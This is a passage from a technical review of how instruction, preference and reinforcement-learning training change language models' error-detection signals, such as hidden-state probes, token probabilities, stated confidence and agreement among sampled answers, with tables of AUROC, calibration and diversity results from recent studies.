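Both probes do slightly better after tuning in both families. Much of the gain at the answer comes from Winogrande, a dataset of pronoun puzzles, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84 in Mistral and from 0.65 to 0.78 in Llama. Without Winogrande, the average gain at the answer is about 0.03 in Mistral and under 0.01 in Llama, so the result is better described as roughly unchanged than as improved.

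The averages also hide some clear losses. On mathematics, the probe at the end of the question fell from 0.83 to 0.72 in Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.72 in Llama. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 0.09 in Mistral and 0.17 in Llama. The probe at the exact answer was more stable, losing at most 0.04 on any dataset.

The TriviaQA results best support the idea that tuning shifts output signals but leaves internal signals steady. In Mistral, tuning lowered the score for the lowest token probability in the answer from 0.85 to 0.74, while the probe went from 0.84 to 0.85. In Llama, the token score fell from 0.82 to 0.79, while the probe went from 0.82 to 0.83. This pattern does not hold generally. On mathematics, tuning lowered the token score from 0.84 to 0.75 in Mistral but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 in Llama, and over all ten datasets the token score hardly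 changed.

Orgad and colleagues did not limit the test to questions that both versions got right or both got wrong, and excluding refusals can remove different questions for each version. A 0.03 change in AUROC could therefore come entirely from a different mix of errors.

Yeom and colleagues found a larger gain. They trained probes on the last layer of base and instruction-tuned models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and read the hidden state before the model had written anything. The probe on the instruction-tuned model had a higher AUROC at all four sizes they compared, by 0.08 on average.

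Part of that gap comes from timing. Given a short-answer prompt, base models tend to write filler words before the answer, so the first position is a poor place to look for signs of an error. Reading the hidden state one token later raised AUROC by 0.030 for base models and by 0.005 for instruction-tuned ones, closing about a third of the gap. Yeom and colleagues found the tuned models' advantage at nearly every layer and argue that tuning changes the representation itself, not only the format of the output. They stored their small and mid-sized models in 4-bit form. They also retrained the probe for each model, so their result does not show whether a probe trained on a base model would still work after tuning.

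They also report that the probability of the correct option, a signal read from the output, has an AUROC 0.29 higher in instruction-tuned models, and conclude that tuning changes the output more than the hidden states. Computing this signal requires the answer key. If a model chooses its most probable option, the correct option will nearly always have a higher probability when the model is right than when it is wrong, so an AUROC close to 1 is almost guaranteed. The instruction-tuned models scored between 0.974 and 0.999. Base models scored between 0.558 and 0.748, perhaps because their first token is often not an option. The gap measures how directly a model answers, and is poor evidence about how well its output reveals errors.

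Probes also remained highly predictive after supervised fine-tuning on tool calls. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before a model wrote a value in a tool call, to predict whether that value would be correct. The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.93 and 0.99 across model sizes, both before and after fine-tuning, and was always higher than that of the token's log-probability. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement to show.

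Ghosh and colleagues also probed a base and an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, but their probes predict disagreement among samples, not errors.

### Whether to retrain the probe

The tests of own-answer errors retrained a probe for each model, while Du and colleagues moved a fixed probe from one model to another. The closest test of a fixed probe over a wider range of sizes concerns harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that use the same alarming words. He then applied them, unchanged, to the developers' instruction-tuned models. (He also tested models distilled from a reasoning model, with similar results.)

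| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on tuned model | Tuned model's own probe | Rotation of the safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The safety direction is a difference in means, like Du and colleagues' truth direction. Tuning rotated it by up to 34°, but the fixed probe's AUROC fell only slightly in one family and rose in the other three. Retraining the probe on the tuned model would have raised AUROC by 0.010 to 0.027 over the fixed probe.

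A probe's direction can rotate a lot with little loss of AUROC. Suppose the two classes form equal, round Gaussian clouds, and the tuned model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.95. The average scores of the two classes are then 2.33 standard deviations apart. A probe that points 30° away keeps cos 30° = 0.87 of this distance, or 2.01, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A probe can therefore transfer without high cosine similarity, and the angle is a poor substitute for testing the probe. Among Tsatsos's tuned models, AUROC did not track the angle closely.

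His result has two limits. He gave the tuned models raw prompts without their chat format, which is not how people use them. His labels also describe the request, so they stay the same when the model changes, whereas an error probe's labels depend on each model's answers.

A probe trained on the base model can work less well as the model is trained further. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe for information in the prompt while the model was trained on coding tasks with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When the probe was kept frozen after training on the base model, its score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When it was retrained at each checkpoint, its score fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The rest of the loss might occur because the later model represents the information less clearly, but the paper does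 not separate this from other causes.

The tool-call results come closest to a test on a model's own errors. *Getting the Parameters Right* reports an AUROC of 0.982 when the probe signal was transferred to the next training checkpoint, but neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike than a base model and its finished Instruct version. It also warns that a probe becomes less accurate outside the dataset, model and sampling temperature it was trained for, and a new probe was trained for each domain.

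None of these studies trains a probe on a base model's wrong answers and then tests it, unchanged, on those of the preference-tuned model. Until someone runs that test, retraining the probe on the tuned model is safer. Tsatsos needed only 450 labelled prompts per probe, and checking an existing probe on the tuned model requires grading some of that model's answers anyway.

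## What instruction and preference tuning do to stated confidence and sampled answers

Tuning leaves much of the truth signal in a model's hidden states intact, but it changes the probabilities the model gives to its answers. Token confidence and sampling agreement both depend on those probabilities. Tuning also affects stated confidence directly, because it trains the text the model writes. After tuning, token confidence, sampling agreement and stated confidence are all usually too high. Rescaling can correct this if the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones. The evidence on whether they do is mixed and differs between the signals.

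### Why preference training narrows the output

Besides rewarding preferred responses, RLHF penalises a model for moving far from the model it started as. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability for answer y, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. The probabilities that best satisfy this objective are:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same target without a separate reward model.

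Suppose the starting model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and people tend to prefer the more probable answers, so that r(y)/β = 1.5 × ln π₀(y). The tuned probabilities are then proportional to π₀(y)^2.5, which gives 0.84, 0.15 and 0.01. Token confidence in the top answer rises from 0.60 to 0.84, and the chance that ten samples all agree rises from 0.6% to 18%. The tuning added no information about which answer is correct, so if 0.60 was a fair estimate, 0.84 is overconfident.

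In this case, tuning has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to 0.4. Sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly.

But suppose that people simply like how the second answer sounds, so its reward multiplies its weight by four. The probabilities become 0.32, 0.63 and 0.05. Changing the temperature can't undo this, because it never changes which answer is most likely. If tuning boosts different answers by different amounts on different questions, it also changes which questions the model is most confident about, and therefore the AUROC.

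Stated confidence depends on what tuning teaches a model to write about itself. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence in instruction-tuned models to a small set of internal components that raise the reported number whether or not the answer is right. Changing only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. The paper suggests that post-training may strengthen this bias, and proposes comparing pretrained, supervised and RLHF checkpoints to test this.

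### Early evidence on calibration

The first evidence came in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities of a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on all three evaluations they plotted. They explain that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward, and warn that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix. This was a quick experiment within a study of base models, and it did not examine ranking.

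Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to find which stage of training worsens calibration. They started from Meta's LLaMA-7B and measured the ECE of its next-token probabilities on ordinary text, entity names in Wikipedia sentences and multiple-choice questions. They then tuned it on either Alpaca or OpenAssistant, two instruction datasets cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's responses from 175 seed tasks, while volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant data.

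Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more training made it worse still. Training on the Alpaca dataset did the most harm. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because its responses are much more alike, although they call this mostly intuition. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so calibration worsened mainly because the probabilities changed. The harm was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

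RLHF of the Alpaca-tuned model did not significantly harm calibration, even after three epochs (passes through the training data). However, the RLHF used LoRA, which limits the damage to calibration according to the same study's results, and it started from a model whose calibration instruction tuning had already worsened. The result shows that light RLHF can leave calibration largely unchanged, but it is weak evidence about the heavier preference tuning in commercial models.

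Later work finds worse calibration after more than one stage of post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that supervised tuning and RLHF together significantly degrade the calibration of next-token probabilities. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted calibration on TriviaQA for OLMo 2, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The checkpoints from every stage they examined were worse calibrated than the base model. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were also worse calibrated than their base models.

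### Rescaling and ranking on the same answers

The main experiment in *BaseCal* also helps to show whether tuning distorts the scale of a model's confidence scores or makes them worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. For each answer a tuned model wrote, Tan, Yang and colleagues computed the average token probability under both the tuned model and its base model. The answers and their labels are the same for both scores, so differences in accuracy cannot affect the comparison.

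They also rescaled the tuned model's probabilities with a single temperature. On TriviaQA they fitted it to labelled answers. For the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the table shows a method called DACA, which picks the temperature that best matches the base model's probabilities. Each cell gives ECE, then the Brier score:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: tuned model | 0.173 / 0.209 | 0.341 / 0.312 | 0.212 / 0.247 |
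| TriviaQA: tuned model, rescaled | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.029 / 0.194 |
| TriviaQA: base model | 0.031 / 0.172 | 0.112 / 0.179 | 0.027 / 0.195 |
| MMLU: tuned model | 0.107 / 0.215 | 0.257 / 0.261 | 0.247 / 0.276 |
| MMLU: tuned model, rescaled | 0.047 / 0.180 | 0.070 / 0.162 | 0.056 / 0.190 |
| MMLU: base model | 0.038 / 0.147 | 0.039 / 0.147 | 0.047 / 0.172 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling with a single temperature removes most of the calibration error, much as it did for Anthropic's model in 2022. The rescaled scores have almost the same Brier score as the base model's scores. Because the answers are identical, the uncertainty part of the Brier score is also identical, so the two sets of scores must have similar resolution. Tuning therefore seems to have damaged only the scale of the scores.

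On MMLU, by contrast, the tuned models' Brier scores are still 0.015 to 0.033 worse than the base models' after rescaling. The remaining ECE gap is too small to explain most of that difference, so the base models' probabilities probably separate right answers from wrong ones better. This inference is indirect, and comparing AUROC on the same answers would settle it. The improvement in ECE also depends on how the temperature is chosen. Fitting it to labels lowered Qwen's ECE on MMLU only from 0.257 to 0.226, far less than DACA did.

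Base models are not always well calibrated either. On two other question sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the base models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.21 and 0.32 on the tuned models' answers. Fitting a temperature to labels reduced the tuned models' ECE to 0.13 or less.

Stated confidence had a lower ECE than the tuned model's token probability in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Its ECE was still between 0.15 and 0.48, so it was poorly calibrated too.

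### Stated confidence in 30 base and tuned models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of base and tuned models. It covers 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, nearly all with 3B to 14B parameters. Each model answered questions from eight classification tasks and reported its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this number with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On two further tasks with free-form answers, they compared stated confidence with the semantic entropy of five sampled answers.

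These two measures, which they call "internal" confidence, both come from the model's output distribution. The study used no probes, so it cannot show whether stated confidence has diverged from the information in the hidden states.

| Measure on the classification tasks | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between setting averages | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Correlation across questions within a setting | 0.118 | 0.172 |
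| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Average probability of the chosen option | 0.57–0.60 | 0.875 |
| ECE of that probability | 0.13–0.14 | 0.286 |
| Accuracy, with guessing set to 0 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The first row compares average option probability with average stated confidence across settings, where a setting is one combination of task, model and prompt. The relationship is weakly positive in base models, where it explains about 7% of the variation, and absent in tuned models. Pooling all the models gives a misleading correlation of 0.48, because tuned models score higher on both measures.

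The second row, which measures whether the two scores move together from question to question, matters more for finding errors. The tuned models do slightly better on it, although the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.054). The drop to zero in the first row therefore does not mean that tuning broke the link between the scores on individual questions. Neither row measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

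The other rows are consistent with narrowing. Tuned models gave their chosen option a much higher probability than base models did, without being more accurate. Option probability was better calibrated than stated confidence in base models, but the two were equally poorly calibrated in tuned models.

The rise in the ECE of stated confidence from 0.191 to 0.287 contradicts Tao and colleagues, who found that post-training lowered this error in six Qwen3 models. Prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues showed the base models two worked examples with confidence scores of 5 and 6, or 4 and 5, and gave the tuned models instructions with one example score or none. In their tests, very high example scores raised the models' stated confidence. The middling scores may therefore have kept the base models' stated confidence lower and closer to their accuracy.

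The association between stated confidence and option probability grew stronger with size in base models but stayed flat or weakened in tuned models. Zhang and colleagues attribute both trends to how much the scores vary. Small base models mostly reported a confidence of 8 or 10, while larger ones used more of the scale. Large tuned models gave nearly every chosen option a probability close to 1, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to correlate with. Cacioli found that stated confidence can also hit a ceiling in small tuned models.

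Zhang and colleagues also fitted regressions that predicted how well the two scores agreed from their means and spreads. Once the regressions included these, whether a model was tuned made no significant difference. Tuning may still matter, because it may act by changing the means and spreads. A wider spread of stated confidence went with a higher correlation between the two scores, but also with a larger gap between them.

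On free-form answers, tuning brought stated confidence closer to sampling agreement. In 18 of 20 comparisons between a Llama or Mistral base model and its tuned version, the tuned version's stated confidence had a higher correlation with semantic entropy (sign reversed so that higher means more confident). The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.40 on TriviaQA and from −0.03 to 0.08 on CoQA, whose questions are about a given passage. Semantic entropy detects many errors on trivia questions, so the higher correlation suggests that stated confidence ranks answers better after tuning, as Tao and colleagues found.

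*MetaFaith* (2025) offers a rare comparison of the two tuning stages. It scores how well the certainty of a model's wording matches its underlying uncertainty, with higher scores being better. The Tülu 3 8B model averaged 0.40 over ten datasets both after supervised tuning and after DPO, though its score fell from 0.45 to 0.28 on MMLU and rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on SciQ. Prompts mattered more, with the best ones raising the 7B OLMo 2 model's score from 0.36 to 0.56.

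### Loss of variety among samples

Rescaling cannot restore sampling agreement as a signal of error if the samples no longer differ. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten answers per question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share of self-consistent errors is at least this high, because their answers need to match only in meaning. At the average slope implied by Tan, Sun and colleagues' figures, a 12% share would lower the AUROC of semantic entropy by about 0.05.

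That figure covers one tuned model and doesn't show how much of the repetition comes from tuning. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared checkpoints of the same model. He drew ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. He grouped answers by overlap in their word pairs, a low-compute substitute for judging meaning.

| Model | Base | After supervised tuning | Finished model |
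|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned into Zephyr with DPO | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | – | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned into Tülu 3 | – | – | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that DPO, not supervised tuning, causes the collapse, but his evidence is the Mistral row, where the changes are tiny. If he used 200 questions, as in several of his other tests, 1.5% is three questions and 4.0% is eight. The change in Qwen3 is large, but he compared only the base and finished models, so any part of its post-training could be responsible. Tülu 3's training also included DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, yet almost none of its questions collapsed, so the details of the training evidently matter more than whether it includes DPO.

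The size of the effect also depends on how the answers are grouped. In Liu's main experiment, 40% of the 790 questions collapsed when answers were grouped by word overlap, and 79% when they were grouped by similarity in meaning. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the 40% only to 38%. Extreme sharpening could explain this small drop. If a question has two possible answers and one has a probability of 0.999, that answer still has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1.5, and ten samples would all agree about 90% of the time.

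Token-level uncertainty fell by less. In the Mistral series, average token entropy went from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised tuning and 0.776 after DPO, about two-thirds of the base value. On the collapsed questions, Liu reports an AUROC of 0.603 for token entropy and 0.500 for sampling methods, whose AUROC is 0.500 by definition because all their scores are tied. On the whole benchmark, token entropy did little better than guessing, at 0.52. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are an unusually hard test for both signals.

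A loss of variety does not necessarily make sampling agreement worse at finding errors. Suppose a simplified version of the signal records only whether the ten samples agree. If they agree on a share R of the right answers and a share W of the wrong ones, then:

AUROC = 0.5 + (R − W) / 2

These invented figures show two ways that tuning could change a base model:

| Model | R | W | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
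| Base | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Tuned, mostly right answers collapse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Tuned, many wrong answers collapse | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Both tuned models vary less than the base model, but sampling agreement becomes a better signal of error in one and a worse signal in the other. Liu's counts by stage combine right and wrong answers, so they cannot show which of these happened. Computing R and W separately for matched base, supervised and DPO checkpoints would show this.

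Preference tuning can also increase variety if the preferred responses are varied. Li, Dai and Li continued training three instruction-tuned models in several ways and measured the AUROC of semantic entropy each time. Their "diverse" supervised data pairs each question with several differently worded versions of the same correct answer. In their DPO data, the preferred response is a list of differently worded answers and the rejected one is a list of near-copies. The figures are averages over TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open:

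| Further training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 0.720 | 0.713 |
| Ordinary supervised | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.743 |
| Diverse supervised | 0.726 | 0.756 | 0.764 |
| Diverse DPO | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.753 |
| Diverse supervised, then DPO | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.775 |

Ordinary supervised tuning improved semantic entropy in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations and accounts for about two-thirds of the average gain from diverse supervised tuning. Supervised tuning therefore does not have to harm sampling agreement. Li, Dai and Li report that answers became more varied in wording on all questions, but more varied in meaning mainly where the model was hallucinating. In the formula, W fell more than R. The models had already been tuned on instructions, so the experiment does not measure the effect of the first round of instruction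 tuning.

### Fine-tuning and the choice of score

Many users fine-tune a finished model again for their own task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested whether common confidence scores still work after this, using six models with up to 14B parameters on English–Afrikaans translation, SQuAD and school mathematics. It covered 12 scores, some based on token probabilities, some on agreement among outputs and some on both. It generated samples using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, instead of ordinary sampling.

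Translations can be partly right, so the study uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of AUROC. PRR measures how much average quality improves as the least confident outputs are discarded. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking worse than random scores below 0. The study calls this calibration, but PRR measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality.

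Across the 216 combinations of score, task and model, PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 and rose in 104. The study concludes that the direction of the change cannot be predicted in advance, but its table of changes gives reason to doubt this. Average token probability and average token entropy measure nearly the same thing in opposite directions. For one model, PRR changed by +0.209 for the first and −0.208 for the second on translation, and by −0.467 and +0.467 on mathematics. This pattern would arise if the calculation treated entropy, which is high when a model is uncertain, as confidence. One score would then improve whenever the other got worse, and rises and falls would be almost equal in number whatever fine-tuning did.

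Starting the comparison before fine-tuning is also a problem, because some models were not really attempting the task then and their scores meant little. When the comparison started after the first epoch instead, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 cases, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

The sign problem is less likely to affect the finding about which score to use. On translation with Qwen2.5-14B, a score based on the ratio between the probabilities of candidate outputs did best in the first epochs, and one based on their sum did better later. Both are meant to rise with confidence, so a reversed sign would not explain the switch. The largest of many epoch-to-epoch changes in PRR was a drop of 0.290, and the typical change was smaller. Because the best score on an early checkpoint may not be the best for the final model, anyone who fine-tunes a model should compare the scores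 again on graded answers from the checkpoint they intend to use.

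## What reasoning training does to sampled answers and token confidence

Reasoning training makes a model's sampled answers agree more often, on both the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. It also changes where in a response token probabilities help find errors. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities at the start of a response are worse than chance at ranking questions, but those of a finished solution can pick out the better solutions.

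### Why rewarding right answers narrows the output

Reasoning training usually uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that passed and lowers the probability of those that failed.

Every right answer earns the same reward, so under the formula for preference tuning, the ratio between the probabilities of two right answers would stay the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrowing to a feedback loop in training. A right answer that starts out slightly more probable than the others is sampled more often, so training reinforces it more often and its lead grows.

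A simplified model shows how this works. Suppose a model chooses directly among three answers, with probability 0.3 for a right answer A, 0.1 for another right answer B and 0.6 for a wrong one. On average, one training step changes the log-weight of each answer by:

change = p × (reward − average reward)

Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward is 0.4. One training step raises A's logit by 0.18 and B's by 0.06, and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.24. The new probabilities are 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. A was 3 times as likely as B and is now 3.4 times as likely, and this ratio grows with each step.

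This model gives no reason to expect wrong answers to become less varied. When two answers are wrong, training lowers the likelier one's probability more, so their probabilities move closer together. If every sampled answer is wrong, every reward equals the average and training changes nothing. But in a real language model, all questions share the same weights, so training on one question also changes the answers to others.

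### 256 answers per question, before and after

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers per question on mathematics problems from two models, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 mathematics model and Qwen2.5-3B, before and after RLVR. They grouped responses with the same final answer, right or wrong, and computed the entropy of the groups. This measure is close to semantic entropy, but the grouping requires no judgement about meaning.

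Entropy fell noticeably in both models at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model rarely or never solved. Training hardly improved success on those questions. In the 1.5B model's training set, the success rate rose by 0.5 percentage points on questions the base model had never solved and by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times. Nearly all the answers to these questions were still wrong, so training mostly reduced the variety of wrong answers. Sampling agreement would therefore make the trained model look more reliable on questions it still cannot answer.

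Kim and colleagues trace this to which questions influence training. If all eight responses in a training group are wrong, the question has no effect on the update. When the base model solves a question one to four times in 256, a group of eight contains at least one right answer only 3% to 12% of the time. When it solves a question 96 times in 256, the group contains both right and wrong answers 98% of the time. The updates therefore come mostly from the easier questions, and they can lower the small chance of a right answer on the hard ones. The trained model never solved three of the 18 test questions that the 1.5B base model had solved one to four times, but 18 questions are too few to measure the size of the effect.

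Results on the 500 test questions show what training changed overall:

| Share of test questions | 1.5B base | 1.5B trained | 3B base | 3B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 60.6% | 74.2% | 54.9% | 63.6% |
| Most common of 256 answers is right | 72.0% | 80.8% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| At least one of 256 answers is right | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Most common answer is wrong, but a right one appears | 25.2% | 16.2% | 19.3% | 16.3% |

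Taking the most common sampled answer instead of a single sample raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points in the 1.5B base model but by 6.6 after reasoning training. In the 3B model, the gain fell from 21.6 to 15.9 points. Voting helps only when samples differ, so the smaller gains fit the fall in entropy.

These figures do not show whether sampling agreement becomes a worse signal of error, because samples agree more both on questions the model learned to solve in training and on those it still gets wrong. Kim and colleagues did not compute an AUROC or split the entropy by whether the most common answer was right. Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off found that wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on, which is some reason for concern. But that comparison switches a mode in a finished model, so it does not isolate the effect of RLVR.

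Agreement is least informative when training rewards it directly. Some methods use no reference answers and reward the most common answer among the samples. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a Qwen3-1.7B base model trained this way quickly collapsed to a single dominant answer per problem. The paper's own method uses formal proofs to check the most common answer before rewarding it, and the number of different answers stayed high throughout training. When the majority answer was rewarded even without a confirming proof, results were worse than with plain majority voting. The paper attributes this to reinforcing a false consensus.

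### Different solutions and different answers

A model can lose variety in its solutions without losing variety in its answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues study solutions, using a benchmark called ModeBench whose problems all have several correct solutions. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it is. Their measure uses only the correct responses:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²

Here q(c) is the share of correct responses that use solution c, so PCMD (pairwise correct-mode diversity) is the chance that two correct responses use different solutions. If a model divides its correct responses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 among four solutions, PCMD is 0.70. If training leaves only two of those solutions, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, PCMD falls to 0.18.

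When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The clearest case was writing short Python functions. The model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards, depending on the method.

The effect on sampling agreement depends on the task. In one task, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 18 from 3, 6 and 9 as 3 + 6 + 9 or as 9 × 6 / 3. These count as different solutions, but a detector that compares final values would find perfect agreement before and after any collapse. In a graph-colouring task, correct responses can give different answers. A detector would treat that disagreement as a sign of error, so a collapse onto one colouring would improve its score on correct responses. PCMD excludes wrong responses, so it cannot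 show whether they also converge.

Commercial models show little variety on these problems. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99.1% of the questions on the three easiest levels correctly, with an average PCMD of 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts. In eight attempts at each of 128 graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol was always correct and gave an average of 1.16 different colourings per problem. This comparison does not show how much of the low variety came from RLVR.

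The training runs also asked for a bare answer without written reasoning, but studies of longer mathematical solutions find a similar narrowing. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compared eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before and after GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. Three measures of diversity fell on all six mathematics benchmarks, the first by 8% to 35%. The measures can disagree. Another version of the model, trained with a method called R1-Zero-Div, scored far above the original on the first measure on every benchmark, but below it on the second measure on five of the six.

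*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a trained model never starting on a valid approach and starting on it but going wrong partway. Sampling agreement can catch the second kind of failure, because solutions that go wrong at different steps are likely to end in different answers. But if every sample takes the same unsuitable approach, they may all reach the same wrong answer.

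Token entropy is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that average uncertainty about the next token differs from the entropy of whole solutions. Among the training methods it compares, Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest token entropy and some of the highest accuracy, while another method kept more entropy but was not the most accurate. Token confidence therefore has to be tested separately.

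### Token confidence before a solution and after it

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran this test on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained three versions on the same mixture of mathematics problems:

- The supervised version learned from long solutions written by a 32B reasoning model, limited to solutions with the right final answer.
- The reinforcement-learned version was trained with GRPO, using only whether the final answer was right.
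- The distilled version wrote its own solutions, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the 32B model. This is on-policy distillation.

Their confidence score differs from token confidence as most studies compute it. At each position it takes the 20 most likely next tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

c = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v), with k = 20

A high score means that one token has nearly all the probability. With k = 3 for simplicity, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1. The score does not depend on which token the model writes next.

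They first computed the score at a single position, before the model had written anything, and tested whether it separated problems the model would solve from those it would not. A problem counted as solved if the most common answer among the sampled solutions was right. They then averaged the score over each finished solution, kept the most confident 10% of 256 solutions per problem, and took a vote among those. The results are averages over four benchmarks, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500:

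| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement-learned | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distilled | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The version trained with reinforcement learning scores worst before reasoning and is the only one that clearly benefits from confidence filtering afterwards. The distilled version shows the opposite pattern.

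The average AUROC of 0.320 is far enough below 0.5 to be informative. On all four benchmarks, the model tended to be more confident at the start of problems it would fail. On MATH500, the largest, the AUROC was 0.255. Reversing the score would give an average of 0.680, the best in the column. Li, Du and colleagues interpret the result as a weak ability to judge difficulty, but a weak signal would give an AUROC near 0.5. Discovering that the score is reversed requires graded answers, and the reversal might not hold on other problems.

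The filtering gain comes largely from a few problems. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, which accounts for about half of the average improvement. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the rise equals between three and four more correct answers. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and 3.5 on MATH500, and did not change on AMC 2023. Li, Du and colleagues repeated the sampling five times but do not report repeating the training, so another training run might give different results.

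### Why the same score fails early and works late

Part of the explanation is that the score has to rank different problems by difficulty before reasoning, but solutions to the same problem after reasoning, when difficulty is constant. A score can do one well and the other badly even if training has no effect on where it is reliable.

How well token confidence separates right from wrong solutions also depends on where the tokens fall in the solution. Li, Du and colleagues plotted confidence along right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, the two curves were almost identical at the start but separated quickly once the model had committed to an approach. Over whole solutions, the right ones clustered at high confidence and many wrong ones scored lower.

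They attribute this to the reward, which depends only on the outcome. The arithmetic of GRPO, which compares each solution's reward with the average for its group, suggests how this could work. If three of eight solutions are right, each right one gets +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375, before scaling. A token that opens all eight solutions receives 3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0, so the reward has no direct effect on it. A token that appears only in the three right solutions, at a point where they have diverged from the others, receives +1.875. Training therefore makes the model more confident in steps that have led to right answers, but does not directly make it less confident at the start of a hard problem. This accounts for an uninformative opening, but a reversed one remains unexplained.

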